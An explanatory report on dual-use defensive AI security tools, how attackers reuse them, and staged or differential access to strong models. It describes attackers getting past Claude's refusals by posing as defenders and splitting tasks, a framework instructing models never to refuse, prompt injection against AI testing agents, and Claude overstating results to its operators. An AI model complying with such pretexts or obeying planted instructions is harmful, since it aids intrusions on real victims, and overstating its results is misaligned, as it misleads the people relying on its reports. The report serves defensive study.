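# Shared AI defences, their use by adversaries, and restraint by one side in security competition

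## What are shared AI defences, and why can they be used to attack?

Shared defensive AI consists of the AI tools, models and data that defenders publish or pool to protect computer systems. Examples include a program for finding security flaws that a university team publishes, and a company's strongest model when the company lets banks and hospitals check their software with it. Nearly all of it is dual-use, meaning it can serve both defence and attack. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, the AI company that made Mythos Preview, report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the company had not trained the model specifically for security work. General gains in coding and reasoning made it better at both repairing flaws and exploiting them.

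By April 2026 that model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced a programme giving selected defenders access to it. A developer with such a model can publish it, give selected users access or withhold it. Each choice helps some defenders and leaves others waiting, and adversaries may meanwhile get an equally capable model from someone else.

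### One flaw, from discovery to repair

An invented case shows where defence and attack overlap. Suppose a hospital runs a free program that opens X-ray images from other clinics. The program doesn't check whether the size written in an image file matches the image's real size, and a wrong figure makes it overwrite memory it shouldn't touch. This mistake is a vulnerability, a flaw in software that an attacker could use. Nobody has noticed it yet, so it is also a zero-day, a vulnerability with no patch because the people who could fix it don't know about it.

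The program's maintainers, the people who look after its code, use an AI agent to find and fix flaws. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as an AI system that can carry out complex tasks and use tools with little or no human oversight. This agent reads the code and picks out places where a mistake looks likely. It makes an image file with a false size and opens it in an isolated copy of the program, which crashes, proving that the flaw is real. The agent then writes a patch, a software change that removes the vulnerability, and tests that the bad file no longer causes a crash and that ordinary X-rays still open. The maintainers review the patch and release it. The hospital is still exposed, because a patch protects only those who install it.

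Real systems work similarly. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) examines the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for systems that find and repair flaws without human help. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran it from 2023 to 2025. A system earned one or two points for a "proof of vulnerability", an input that makes the program misbehave, and three to six for a patch that removed the flaw and kept the program working. The organisers weighted the points by how much work each result saved a developer.

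An attacker who wants to get into the hospital has to read the code, suspect a flaw and make the crashing file, just as the maintainers do. The attacker then wants an exploit, which is code or a method that uses a vulnerability. The crashing file is already a crude exploit because it can stop the X-ray program from working. An exploit that takes control of the machine is much harder to make. That difficulty gave defenders some protection for a while, but it has fallen quickly. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned the vulnerabilities it found in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. In a repeat of the experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits.

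Repairing a flaw, testing the repair and deploying it help only the defender, except that a published patch shows everyone where the flaw was. These steps are also hard to do well. A patch has to work for every user of the program, while an exploit has to work only once, on one target. *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on automated repair, points out that a patch can stop the triggering input, pass the program's tests and still be wrong, which is why the contest's organisers checked patches by hand.

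The contest gives some reason to think that somebody could build a tool that only repairs flaws. In the semifinal, a team could score with a patch only if it had proved the flaw itself, and the organisers dropped this rule because it held back systems that were good at patching but bad at searching. One finalist passed suspected flaws to its patch-writing component without proving them. However, in DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the programme's manager, Andrew Carney, points to evidence that finding a flaw may help a system write the patch. A repair-only tool looks feasible but weaker, and its users would still have to learn of the flaw from somewhere.

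How much control anyone has over the agent depends on the model inside it. If the model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can watch the requests and refuse some of them. The developer of an open-weight model has published its trained parameters, so anyone can run and alter the model, and nobody can recall it. Bengio and colleagues note that attackers can use such models offline, beyond any oversight.

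### What defenders share

Open-source testing tools are programs whose code anyone may read, run and change. Many are fuzzers, which feed a program many random inputs and watch for crashes. All seven finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge agreed to release their AI systems as open-source tools too. DARPA reports that in the final these systems found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted in real software and patched 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted.

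Access to strong models works differently, because the developer lets others use the model but keeps the model itself. In April 2026, Anthropic opened Mythos Preview to a group of companies including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. OpenAI runs a similar scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, for tasks such as reviewing code and analysing malware. It offers a more specialised model to defenders whose authorised work is still refused, such as those who test a system by attacking it with the owner's permission.

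Defenders also share information about flaws, usually through coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the maintainers privately, gives them time to prepare a patch, and then publishes the details. Carlini and colleagues commit Anthropic to publishing no later than 135 days after the report to the maintainers. Secret, unpatched flaws accumulate during the waiting period. When Carlini and colleagues wrote, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found, and the rest would have been very valuable to a thief.

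Pooled threat data is information about attacks that organisations share to warn one another, such as samples of malicious software or the network addresses an intruder used. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a consultation by the US science academies, expects AI to make this sharing easier by combining threat reports automatically.

### Five routes from defence to attack

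An adversary can benefit from all this by five routes:

1. Reusing a published tool: the attacker downloads a flaw-finding system and runs it on somebody else's software.
2. Posing as a defender: the attacker passes as a security professional and so gets a model that refuses less than the public version.
3. Copying or stealing a model: the attacker takes the trained parameters from the developer's computers, or uses distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.
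4. Learning from disclosed flaws and patches: the attacker works back from a warning or a repair to the flaw and strikes those who have not installed the patch, a job for which Google has found a purpose-made AI framework, according to Laurente-Ticong (2026), in *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits*.
5. Compromising the defensive tool itself: the attacker feeds corrupted data or hidden instructions to an AI system that guards a network, so that it misses an attack or assists one.

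A developer can close the account of an attacker who posed as a defender, but nobody can withdraw a tool that thousands of people have downloaded. The risk from disclosure is even harder to remove, because telling every hospital about a patch also tells attackers. Open-source projects rely on embargoes, periods in which a few people prepare the repair in private, but these now protect less than they did, because a rumour about the flaw may be enough for an attacker to find an exploit. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose AI agents found an exploit from a rough idea of what the flaw concerned, well before the public patch.

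Attackers can also copy a model to find ways to evade it, even if they don't want to use its abilities. *Exploiting AI for Attacks* (Schröer, Pajola and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers queried a security company's malware detector, built an imitation from its outputs and used the imitation to develop malware that the original would miss. The same survey covers poisoning, in which an attacker adds doctored samples to a detector's training data so that it classes malicious software as harmless. Pooled threat data is an obvious target for poisoning if members do not check what they receive.

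### The offence–defence balance

The offence–defence balance is how hard it is to attack successfully compared with defending successfully. The idea comes from military strategy and international relations, where scholars use it to judge how likely states are to fight. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, apply it to AI and name six factors that shape it: the system's raw capability, who has access to it, how easily people can adapt it, how its developer releases it, what safeguards it has, and the social setting.

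The hospital example shows why adoption matters so much. The hospital is exposed from the day an attacker has a working exploit until the day it installs the patch, or not at all if it installs the patch first. Suppose the attacker needs 10 days from the patch's release to work out an exploit from it. The hospital takes 30 days to install the patch, of which 3 are technical work and 27 are spent waiting for approvals and a quiet night, so it is exposed for 20 days. Now suppose both sides get an AI system that does technical work ten times as fast. The attacker is ready on day 1 and the hospital on about day 27, so the exposure grows to about 26 days even though both sides have the same tool. If the hospital also cut its waiting to half a day, it would install the patch before the attacker was ready.

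The figures are invented, but the National Academies describe the same imbalance. Searching for flaws and developing exploits can easily be cut to fewer steps and less time. Checking alerts, coordinating teams and installing patches are harder to shorten, because they involve many systems and a careless change can break something that people depend on. Bengio and colleagues add that AI security tools have no standard quality checks, which makes the tools hard to adopt in critical sectors, while attackers need no such assurance. Organisations that are slow to modernise are at the greatest disadvantage. They must look for every flaw, because an attacker can use any that they have not found and fixed, as *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) observes in a study of these organisations.

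Publication does not guarantee adoption either. Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *OSS-CRS* that all seven published systems from the AI Cyber Challenge were largely unusable outside the teams that built them, because each depended on the competition's cloud infrastructure, which no longer existed. After they moved the winning system to a framework that runs on ordinary local machines, it found 10 previously unknown bugs in 8 open-source projects. The same obstacle presumably slowed attackers, though a well-staffed adversary could have done the same engineering and would have had no reason to announce it.

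Most forecasts of whether AI will favour attackers or defenders are conditional. The National Academies think that AI favours attackers in the near term and may favour defenders later, because defenders can see the whole of their own systems and can have AI check them continuously. Carlini and colleagues expect the same, based on the history of fuzzers, which helped attackers at first and are now a mainstay of defence. The precedent is encouraging but not a close match, because a fuzzer reports a crash and leaves a skilled person to write the exploit, whereas Mythos Preview can write the exploit too. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks defenders could gain more than attackers if they keep pace with faster discovery, but calls that advantage "far from guaranteed". *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists 44 expected effects without combining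 them into one answer. That seems right, because a browser maker with automatic updates and a hospital with a 30-day queue face the same attackers. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) finds that AI is already measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation.

### Holding back

Unilateral restraint means giving up or delaying a capability, or some use of it, without a binding promise that rivals will do the same. Examples include a state that stops building a weapon while its neighbours continue, and a company that completes a model but keeps it off the market, as Anthropic did when it announced Mythos Preview with no plan for general release. Restraint may reassure rivals or only leave the restrained side weaker. This question is tied to the security dilemma, in which steps one side takes for its own safety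 make the other less safe. With AI models, rivals may also soon catch up. The National Academies judge that limits on access can give defenders time but are unlikely to last as advanced capabilities spread, partly through open-weight models.

Withholding a shared defence is a form of unilateral restraint. The developer gives up the protection that wide release would bring in order to deny adversaries the same tool. The value of this restraint depends on what rivals do. If another developer releases an equally capable model a month later, withholding has delayed adversaries by only a month, and it has delayed the defenders who were not given access by just as long.

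## How have attackers used what defenders share?

Since 2025, security companies, AI developers and government agencies have caught attackers reusing published testing tools, posing as defenders, mining shared information about flaws and tampering with security software. The quality of the evidence varies widely. The weakest is a boast on a criminal forum. Finding a tool on a server is better evidence, but it shows only that somebody installed it, not what they did with it. The strongest evidence comes from an attacker's own working files or from investigators who have examined a victim's systems.

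### Reused testing tools

A penetration test is an attack that a system's owner authorises to find weaknesses before criminals do. Criminals have long used testers' software for their own attacks. The standard precedent is Cobalt Strike, which was made for legitimate testing and later became a favourite among cybercriminals.

The newer tools connect a language model to existing testing programs. The model picks a program, runs it and uses the result to choose what to try next. Someone who could not operate the programs themselves can now state a goal in ordinary words instead.

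HexStrike AI is a free platform that links AI models to more than 150 security tools. Its makers offer it for authorised testing and security contests. Check Point Research's *Check Point unpacks Hexstrike-AI, where AI orchestration meets real-world Zero-Day exploits* (September 2025) described criminals discussing, within hours of its release, how to use it. According to The Hacker News, a security news site, some claimed to have used it to break in through three flaws that the software company Citrix had disclosed the week before, and offered other criminals lists of machines that looked vulnerable. All of this evidence comes from forum posts. People who sell access to other people's computers have a reason to exaggerate, and Check Point identified no victim.

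Better evidence came eight months later, in May 2026, when Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described an attacker with suspected links to China who used HexStrike and a similar tool, Strix, against a Japanese technology firm and a prominent East Asian cybersecurity platform. The attacker gave HexStrike a memory system that kept a running record of each target's exposed machines, so that the agent could switch between scanning programs based on its own reasoning. Strix, which runs several agents together, looked for vulnerabilities and checked whether they were real. Google saw the tools used against real targets, which the forum posts had not shown, but it reports no resulting breach.

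Villager, a testing tool from a Chinese group called Cyberspike, is a weaker case. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Villager Pen Testing Tool Hits 11,000 PyPI Downloads* reports nearly 11,000 downloads in its first two months. Downloads do not show misuse, since researchers, students and automatic copying services also download software. Straiker, the security company that drew attention to Villager, spoke of "active use" because copies had turned up on VirusTotal, a file-scanning service, but this shows little more than that somebody had a copy and submitted it. It is also doubtful that Villager is a defensive tool. Cyberspike had previously repackaged known hacking programs, and Villager runs its work in self-destructing containers to hinder forensic investigators, a feature that an authorised tester would seldom need.

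### The firewall campaign

Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries, according to *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), a report from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS. A firewall controls the traffic entering and leaving a network, so whoever runs it can see much of what is behind it. The firewalls' owners had left the management pages open to the internet, with weak passwords and no second login step, and the attacker tried commonly reused passwords on a very large number of them. Amazon saw no sign that the attacker used a flaw in the firewalls themselves. Inside several organisations, the attacker copied complete password databases. The attacker also targeted backup servers, as criminals often do before encrypting a victim's files and demanding a ransom.

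Amazon's evidence is unusually good because the attacker had left attack plans, victims' settings and source code unencrypted on a server that anyone could reach. The files showed an attacker of low to medium skill who relied on at least two commercial AI services for nearly everything, including writing tools, planning each intrusion and estimating the chances of success. The attacker could run standard tools but couldn't repair an exploit that failed. Some of the attack plans cited academic research on offensive AI agents.

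This attacker usually failed against patched software or closed ports, and then looked for an easier target. In notes on one victim, the attacker described its main systems as "well-protected". AI let the attacker try hundreds of systems in dozens of countries, but it gave little help in breaking into those that were properly secured. Ordinary precautions, such as installing patches and requiring a second login step, were therefore enough for the organisations that had taken them. They did not reduce the number of attacks, though, because an attacker who moves on attacks someone else, most likely an organisation with no security staff. The finding also comes from a single attacker using the AI services of early 2026, so we can infer little from it about what a skilled team could do with better models.

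Amazon published an internet address that the attacker had used, and Team Cymru, a company that monitors internet traffic, found CyberStrikeAI running there. CyberStrikeAI is an open-source platform that connects an AI model to more than 100 security tools. Team Cymru's *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage* also documents traffic between that address and FortiGate firewalls. The Hacker News reported this as proof that the attacker had carried out the campaign with CyberStrikeAI, but the evidence shows only that the tool was on the attacker's server and that the server contacted the firewalls. It does not show which program the attacker used to break in, and Amazon's own account of the attacker's software does not mention CyberStrikeAI.

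Team Cymru counted 21 addresses running the platform between 20 January and 26 February 2026, after seeing few around its publication the previous November. It suspects the developer of ties to the Chinese state, partly because the developer's public profile mentioned an award, in a line the developer later deleted, from a vulnerability database that China's Ministry of State Security oversees. The developer had also published ransomware and instructions for getting round a chatbot's refusals and described all of it as research and learning, and often the only basis for calling a tool like this defensive is its publisher's own description.

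### The attempt to withdraw CyberStrikeAI

ThreatBook, a Chinese security company, bought CyberStrikeAI in late September 2026 and removed the open-source version two months later because attackers were abusing it. By then, other users had made more than 1,300 forks, or copies they can change and maintain themselves, and some remain available, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026). ThreatBook could only warn people that copies found elsewhere may be unsafe.

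The evidence of misuse had become firmer in those last months. The security company TrendAI analysed CyberStrikeAI activity against targets in Japan, according to The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026). Kaspersky, a Russian security company, described a campaign against educational organisations in Africa and Latin America in which attackers who had already broken in used CyberStrikeAI to extend their access until they controlled the whole network. Unlike Team Cymru, Kaspersky could connect the tool to a particular stage of particular intrusions.

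### Artex and Cairn

By November 2026 two other open-source frameworks, Artex and Cairn, had become more prominent than HexStrike. TechSpot's *FBI says hackers are using an autonomous AI tool* (2026) describes Artex as one of the platforms that security teams use to test their own defences. On 13 November the FBI warned that attackers had used Artex worldwide and that some had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. Sabin's *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools* (2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike saw one group target more than 200 organisations with Artex in 11 days, though the group presumably breached far fewer.

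Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, traced 25 operations that used Cairn against at least 19 organisations in August and September 2026. The attackers gained access or took data at 10 of them, according to *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (Zorz, 2026). They often typed little more than a web domain and a one-line goal. Single operations lasted from 20 minutes to more than 50 hours. The targets included semiconductor suppliers, defence bodies and human rights groups, and Unit 42 has moderate confidence that the operators were gathering intelligence for China.

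The operators ran a modified copy of Cairn with an add-on, missing from the public version, for exploiting flaws. For one target, they also supplied network addresses and shared passwords that somebody had collected beforehand. The 10 breaches therefore show what a prepared team did with a free framework, and a beginner might well do worse.

Several smaller reports describe similar misuse. Bureau of AI's *Hackers abused AntiFox AI pentesting tool to steal credentials* (2026) says the security company Arctic Wolf found attackers using AntiFox, another open-source testing platform, to search compromised systems for passwords. Anthropic found attackers using PentAGI, a public framework of the same type, or tools derived from it. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), one of them was a lone French-speaking activist who targeted 42 political parties, media outlets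 and related organisations and broke into at least 14.

### Attackers who posed as defenders

Attackers who use a testing framework still need a model that will carry out the attack, and models often refuse. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group that had got round such refusals by telling Claude, Anthropic's model, that they worked for legitimate security firms and were carrying out defensive tests. They also divided each intrusion into small technical tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

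Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, but people made the most important decisions. They chose the targets, when to move from scouting to breaking in, and which data to take. In one sequence Anthropic describes, Claude worked for between one and four hours, while the human operator spent between two and ten minutes reviewing findings and approving the attack. Claude also overstated its results. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its claims.

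Anthropic could see the requests to Claude directly, so its evidence of what the operators asked and how fast the model worked is about as strong as it could be. Its evidence is weaker on who the operators were and what happened inside the victims' networks. The company named no victims and published no technical traces that outsiders could use to check the attribution. It also had mixed motives, because the case showed its detection working, but only after its safeguards had failed.

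Google has seen similar pretences. One group told Gemini, Google's model, to act as a senior security auditor while it looked for flaws in routers and other devices. Fir Risk's *Same AI, Different Mission* cites an earlier Google report that the Chinese group APT31 invented scenarios involving HexStrike to get Gemini to write tests against targets in the United States. The published tool was useful there partly because it made the request sound like a security tester's.

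The pretence works because a tester and an intruder can send the same request. Only the tester has the owner's permission, and a model can't check that from the conversation. The Cairn operators exploited this by opening their instructions with a statement that every job was authorised testing. Each operation also generated a document declaring that the client had approved the work. They used models from the Chinese developers Zhipu and DeepSeek, and none refused. Cairn's standard instructions already include an order never to refuse a task, so it's hard to know how much the forged paperwork contributed.

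Anthropic eventually detected the 2025 group through its sustained activity and closed its accounts over the following ten days. It could not have done this if the group had been running an open-weight model, which doesn't require an account.

### Shared information about flaws

Defenders have published descriptions of software flaws for decades, because people can't fix or avoid flaws they don't know about. Language models have given old descriptions a new use. WooYun was a Chinese bug-bounty platform, a service through which outsiders report flaws to companies, usually for a reward. Somebody has condensed more than 85,000 cases WooYun collected between 2010 and 2016 into a free add-on for Claude's coding tool. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw attackers experimenting with the add-on.

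The add-on steers the model towards the same kinds of mistake as in past cases by adding those cases to the text it reads before examining a program, without retraining it. The gain is greatest for errors of logic, such as a shop's website that accepts whatever price the customer's browser sends. A fuzzer would miss this error because nothing crashes. A company reviewing its own website would benefit from the add-on just as much. Google describes only experiments and ties no victim to the archive, so this case shows an opportunity more than a harm. It also shows how hard it is to judge the risk of publishing, because the people who wrote those reports could hardly have foreseen a machine that would read all of them.

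More recent reports are also useful to attackers. Anthropic describes a member of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment, who appeared to collect bug-bounty submissions to learn about particular targets. The attacker also claimed to have earned legitimate bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies they had broken into and extorted.

A patch reveals the flaw it fixes, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of the program. If only the new version of the hospital's X-ray program checks the size of an image, a reader can guess that the old version mishandles images of some sizes. This comparison used to take an expert's time. Google observed APT45, a North Korean group, sending an AI model thousands of repetitive requests to analyse published vulnerabilities and test whether demonstration exploits for them worked. Google thinks the group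 could hardly have managed such a large stock of exploits without AI. Anthropic reports that the criminals it investigated regularly raced to exploit newly patched flaws.

#### Microsoft's early warnings

Microsoft tries to give defenders a head start in that race. Since 2008, its Active Protections Program has told selected security companies about flaws before the patches come out, so that they can prepare protection for their customers. Until 2025, members could also receive proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates the flaw and so is close to an exploit. The program doesn't require AI, but it has the same weakness as any scheme that gives a chosen group early access, because it depends on every member keeping the secret.

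In July 2025 attackers broke into more than 400 systems through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organisation. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw* reports that members of the programme received notice of the flaws on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. According to Microsoft's analysis, reported by ProPublica, Chinese hackers began exploiting the flaws as early as 7 July, a day before the patch. Dustin Childs, who works on threat awareness at the security company Trend Micro, thought the "likeliest scenario" was that someone in the programme had used the information to build the exploits.

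The timing fits a leak, but it also fits attackers finding the flaws themselves or learning of them from someone outside the programme. Microsoft investigated, but no member has been publicly shown to be responsible, so the 2025 leak remains a suspicion. An earlier leak is better established. According to Cyber Security News, Microsoft expelled a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPtech, in 2012 for leaking proof-of-concept code for a Windows flaw.

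In July 2025, without waiting for proof, Microsoft cut back early access for members in countries that require companies to report vulnerabilities to the government, including China (Bloomberg, *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws*, 2025). About a dozen Chinese companies belonged to the programme. Instead of code, they now get a general written description when the patch comes out, according to Windows Central. The rule addresses a real problem, because a member could obey its own country's law and still pass vulnerability details to people who attack others. But it also delays protection for the customers of honest Chinese security firms, who did nothing wrong.

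### Attacks through the defensive tools themselves

Many software teams have an automated pipeline that builds, tests and scans their program whenever someone changes it. The pipeline holds the passwords and digital keys needed to publish the finished program. A scanner that runs inside the pipeline could easily steal them.

On 19 March 2026, thousands of pipelines set up to run Trivy, a free and widely trusted security scanner from Aqua Security, ran a credential-stealing program instead. *When the Security Scanner Became the Weapon* (Hartman and Johnson, 2026) reports that a criminal group called TeamPCP had taken over an Aqua account weeks earlier and used it to replace the code behind 76 of the 77 version labels of Trivy's pipeline component. Teams that requested a specific trusted version got the malicious code under the same label.

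The attackers used credentials stolen in one attack to carry out the next. On 20 March they spread a self-copying program through more than 66 packages of JavaScript code this way. On 23 March they took over components from Checkmarx, another security company. Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing 'TeamPCP' Supply-Chain Campaign* (2026), a government advisory, lists two pipeline components and two extensions for programmers' editing software. On 24 March the attackers released two poisoned versions of LiteLLM, a program that organisations use to send requests to many AI providers. LiteLLM's makers had scanned their software with Trivy, and the false scanner had stolen their publishing key. The public software library that distributes LiteLLM blocked the bad versions after about three hours, but people were downloading the program some 3.6 million times a day.

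Hartman and Johnson count LiteLLM among the security tools in the attack, which is a loose use of the term. LiteLLM is a gateway to AI models, and it was valuable to the thieves because it often stores the keys for every AI provider an organisation uses. The security tools that TeamPCP hit were Trivy and the Checkmarx components.

This case has the strongest evidence of any here. The affected companies published their own notices, and Google's Mandiant unit handled many of the break-ins that followed. Hartman and Johnson cite a Mandiant estimate of more than 1,000 affected online-software environments. They also point out that the most diligent organisations, which scanned every build, were the most exposed. That is true of those few days in March, but it is a poor reason to scan less, because a team that rarely scans leaves flaws in its own software for longer.

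Trivy is a conventional scanner. An AI agent doing the same job would hold the same keys, and attackers would have another way to hijack it, because an agent can mistake text it reads for instructions. In 2025 Víctor Mayoral-Vilches and Per Mannermaa Rynning described how a system under test could plant hidden instructions for an AI testing agent and take control of the tester's computer. Anthropic has since reported a real attack of this kind, in which a Russian-speaking criminal fed malicious instructions to a company's automated system for evaluating AI and obtained the keys it held for several AI providers. That system was not a security product, but a security agent that reads untrusted files has the same weakness.

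### Scale, skill and the missing comparison

Unit 42 concluded from the Cairn operations that AI had increased the volume and coverage of attacks but not their complexity. The attackers exploited familiar flaws, such as default passwords and old vulnerabilities with published patches. Anthropic reached much the same view of the operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. None depended on a wholly new technique, but individuals handled dozens of victims in parallel and completed some breaches in two or three hours. According to CyberInsider's summary of Google's tracker for the third quarter of 2026, Google had still found no attacker who ran the whole process, from discovering a zero-day to using it on a real target, without human help.

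Attackers are also becoming more skilled, though the clearest signs come from their use of general-purpose models, not published testing tools. In May 2026 Google disclosed the first zero-day exploit that it believes an attacker developed with AI. Criminals had planned to use it on a large scale against a popular system administration tool. The exploit bypassed the tool's second login step but still required a valid password. Google inferred that AI was involved from the code's textbook style, abundant explanatory comments and apparently made-up severity score. Anthropic describes a Chinese-speaking group, including at least two undergraduates, that used Claude to automate its research and found more than a dozen possible zero-days in network devices in one month.

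None of this evidence shows how many attacks would have happened anyway. Criminals were guessing firewall passwords long before they had language models, and inside victims' networks the firewall attacker mostly used standard tools that human intruders already used. Amazon judges that such a campaign would once have needed a larger and more skilled team. That is plausible, but it is an expert's opinion, and nobody has compared similar attackers with and without the shared tools.

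The way attackers obtained their frameworks can partly substitute for that comparison. The state-sponsored group of 2025 built its own framework, although it used open-source testing programs within it. The French-speaking activist relied on public frameworks. If PentAGI had never appeared, the state group would probably have lost nothing, while the activist would have lost a good deal. Publication seems to matter most for attackers who have motive but few resources, and some of those would have found another tool.

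The record of cases is also lopsided. Anthropic writes that its examples are not typical misuse, and it can see only what people do with its own models. Most of the other reports come from companies that sell protection. Careless attackers, like the one who left plans on an open server, are the easiest to catch, so the published cases may understate how skilled attackers are. Defensive use is hardly recorded at all. More than 7,400 people had marked CyberStrikeAI as a favourite on GitHub, the site that hosted it, but nobody knows how many of them used it to test their own systems, or how many break-ins they prevented. Its withdrawal might have allowed a before-and-after comparison, but so many copies still circulate that attackers have lost very little that anyone could measure.

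## How do developers give powerful models to defenders first?

When ThreatBook withdrew CyberStrikeAI, other people already held more than 1,300 copies. A developer can avoid this through staged release, which means opening a model to wider groups in steps, with checks between the steps. OpenAI made the best-known early attempt in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any text in a plausible style. In February it published only the smallest of four versions, because it feared that people would use the largest to produce fake news, impersonate others and write spam. It published larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. Between releases, it looked for signs of misuse and let several universities study unpublished versions.

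By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, perhaps because the delay had helped or because the danger had been small from the start. By August two graduate students at Brown University had already trained and published their own version of the full-size model, using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, so OpenAI withheld very little by waiting another three months.

The delay in releasing GPT-2 gave everyone the same extra time. Researchers used it to study machine-written text and ways of detecting it, but defenders such as hospitals did not need GPT-2 to protect their networks. A model that finds software flaws is different because it is also the best tool for preparing for attackers who have a similar model. If the developer withholds it from everyone, the flaws remain and the delay achieves little. Developers have therefore moved from delaying misuse to equipping defenders.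 This approach, known as differential access, means deciding who may use a capability so that defenders gain more from it than attackers.

### The differential access framework

A 2025 framework turned this idea into a procedure. It addresses a habit among developers of judging a capability only by its harmful uses, without considering which defenders could safely use it.

Under the framework, developers promote access to low-risk capabilities. They may publish the model, or offer defenders early trials, discounts and training to encourage them to adopt it. They manage access to riskier capabilities by giving fuller versions to users who pass checks and a limited version to everyone else. They deny access by default to the most dangerous capabilities, such as those that would give a criminal gang the abilities of a state, and admit only a few defenders. Some defenders should benefit even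 then, because a hostile state may build or steal an equal model while everyone else is unprepared.

The procedure has six steps. Suppose a town's water utility asks to use a developer's model that is very good at finding flaws. The utility serves 9,000 homes and has one employee who looks after its computers.

1. **Assess the model.** The framework borrows a scale from the UK's AI Security Institute that runs from 0, no skill, to 6, the skill of a well-resourced state. This model scores 5 at finding flaws and 2 at analysing network traffic. The developer goes by the higher score.
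2. **Set a goal.** "Make water supplies safer" would justify admitting almost anyone. "Remove flaws from the control software that small utilities use" points to the few companies that write it.
3. **Assess the defenders.** The developer looks at each defender's maturity, meaning how secure it is and how readily it can adopt new tools, and its criticality, meaning how much depends on it. The utility is critical but immature. Its one employee could not check hundreds of reported flaws, and a thief with that employee's password would get the model too. The company that writes the control software is both critical and mature.
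4. **Choose an approach.** A score of 5 is too high for open release, so the developer manages access. The software company gets the model and the utility does not.
5. **Plan the release.** The developer gives the company early access, for which the framework suggests a standard 90 days for major software makers. It also offers technical help, and a discount to a security firm that will look after the utilities.
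6. **Choose technical controls.** The company's staff log in with physical security keys, may examine only their own code, and agree to let the developer monitor their use.

The utility gets a patch and perhaps a service contract. This is sensible, but it depends on the software company being willing to do the work. The framework generally requires more maturity for more capable models, so the organisations with the weakest defences have the least access to the strongest tools. It acknowledges that this could widen existing inequalities and proposes favouring suppliers whose work protects many others.

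A model that finds software flaws may also be the wrong tool for a water utility. In three of the five cyberattacks or campaigns against critical infrastructure that the framework reviews, the attackers exploited no major software flaw. In the 2020 attacks on Israeli water systems, they got in through internet-facing remote-management pages with weak logins. A less capable model that checks settings would have been more useful, and the developer could have offered it to every utility at little risk.

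The framework also sketches four schemes. In the first, start-ups and established suppliers that protect energy systems get early access, and governments help them test and sell their products. The second lets authorised security researchers make requests, such as for a demonstration exploit, that a filter blocks for everyone else. In the third, a small group of major software makers and security companies work together to find and repair flaws before their products come out. In the fourth, which suits the most dangerous models, the owner lets almost nobody use the model directly but runs simulated attacks for defenders and tells them what it finds.

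All of this is an untested planning aid. It sets no minimum level of maturity, so two careful developers could follow the same six steps and admit different people. It also calls for much more work on which AI-assisted attacks are realistic, since a developer can't judge the right level of restriction without knowing that.

### What each control is meant to stop

The group that used Claude for espionage in 2025 got past its refusals partly by claiming to work for security firms. Identity checks require proof of such claims. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, an individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while an organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. A small penetration-testing firm without recognised accreditation that wants permission for offensive work must have been registered for at least a year. It also needs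 public information about its services, two certified testers and a recent client reference, contract or test report. These rules should stop a casual impostor, but they would be much less of an obstacle to a state that can set up a real company and wait a year.

Developers also try to stop thieves from using an approved user's access. Programs usually connect to a model with an API key, a string of characters that works for whoever holds it. Anthropic therefore requires approved organisations to replace these keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 its entry tier will no longer accept long-lived ones. Since 1 September, OpenAI has required physical security keys for individual accounts in Daybreak, its programme for defenders, according to the company's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026).

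Capability tiers limit the damage when a check fails, because an impostor who gets into the lowest tier still can't use all of the model's capabilities. OpenAI says that more powerful or permissive access calls for stronger vetting and closer monitoring.

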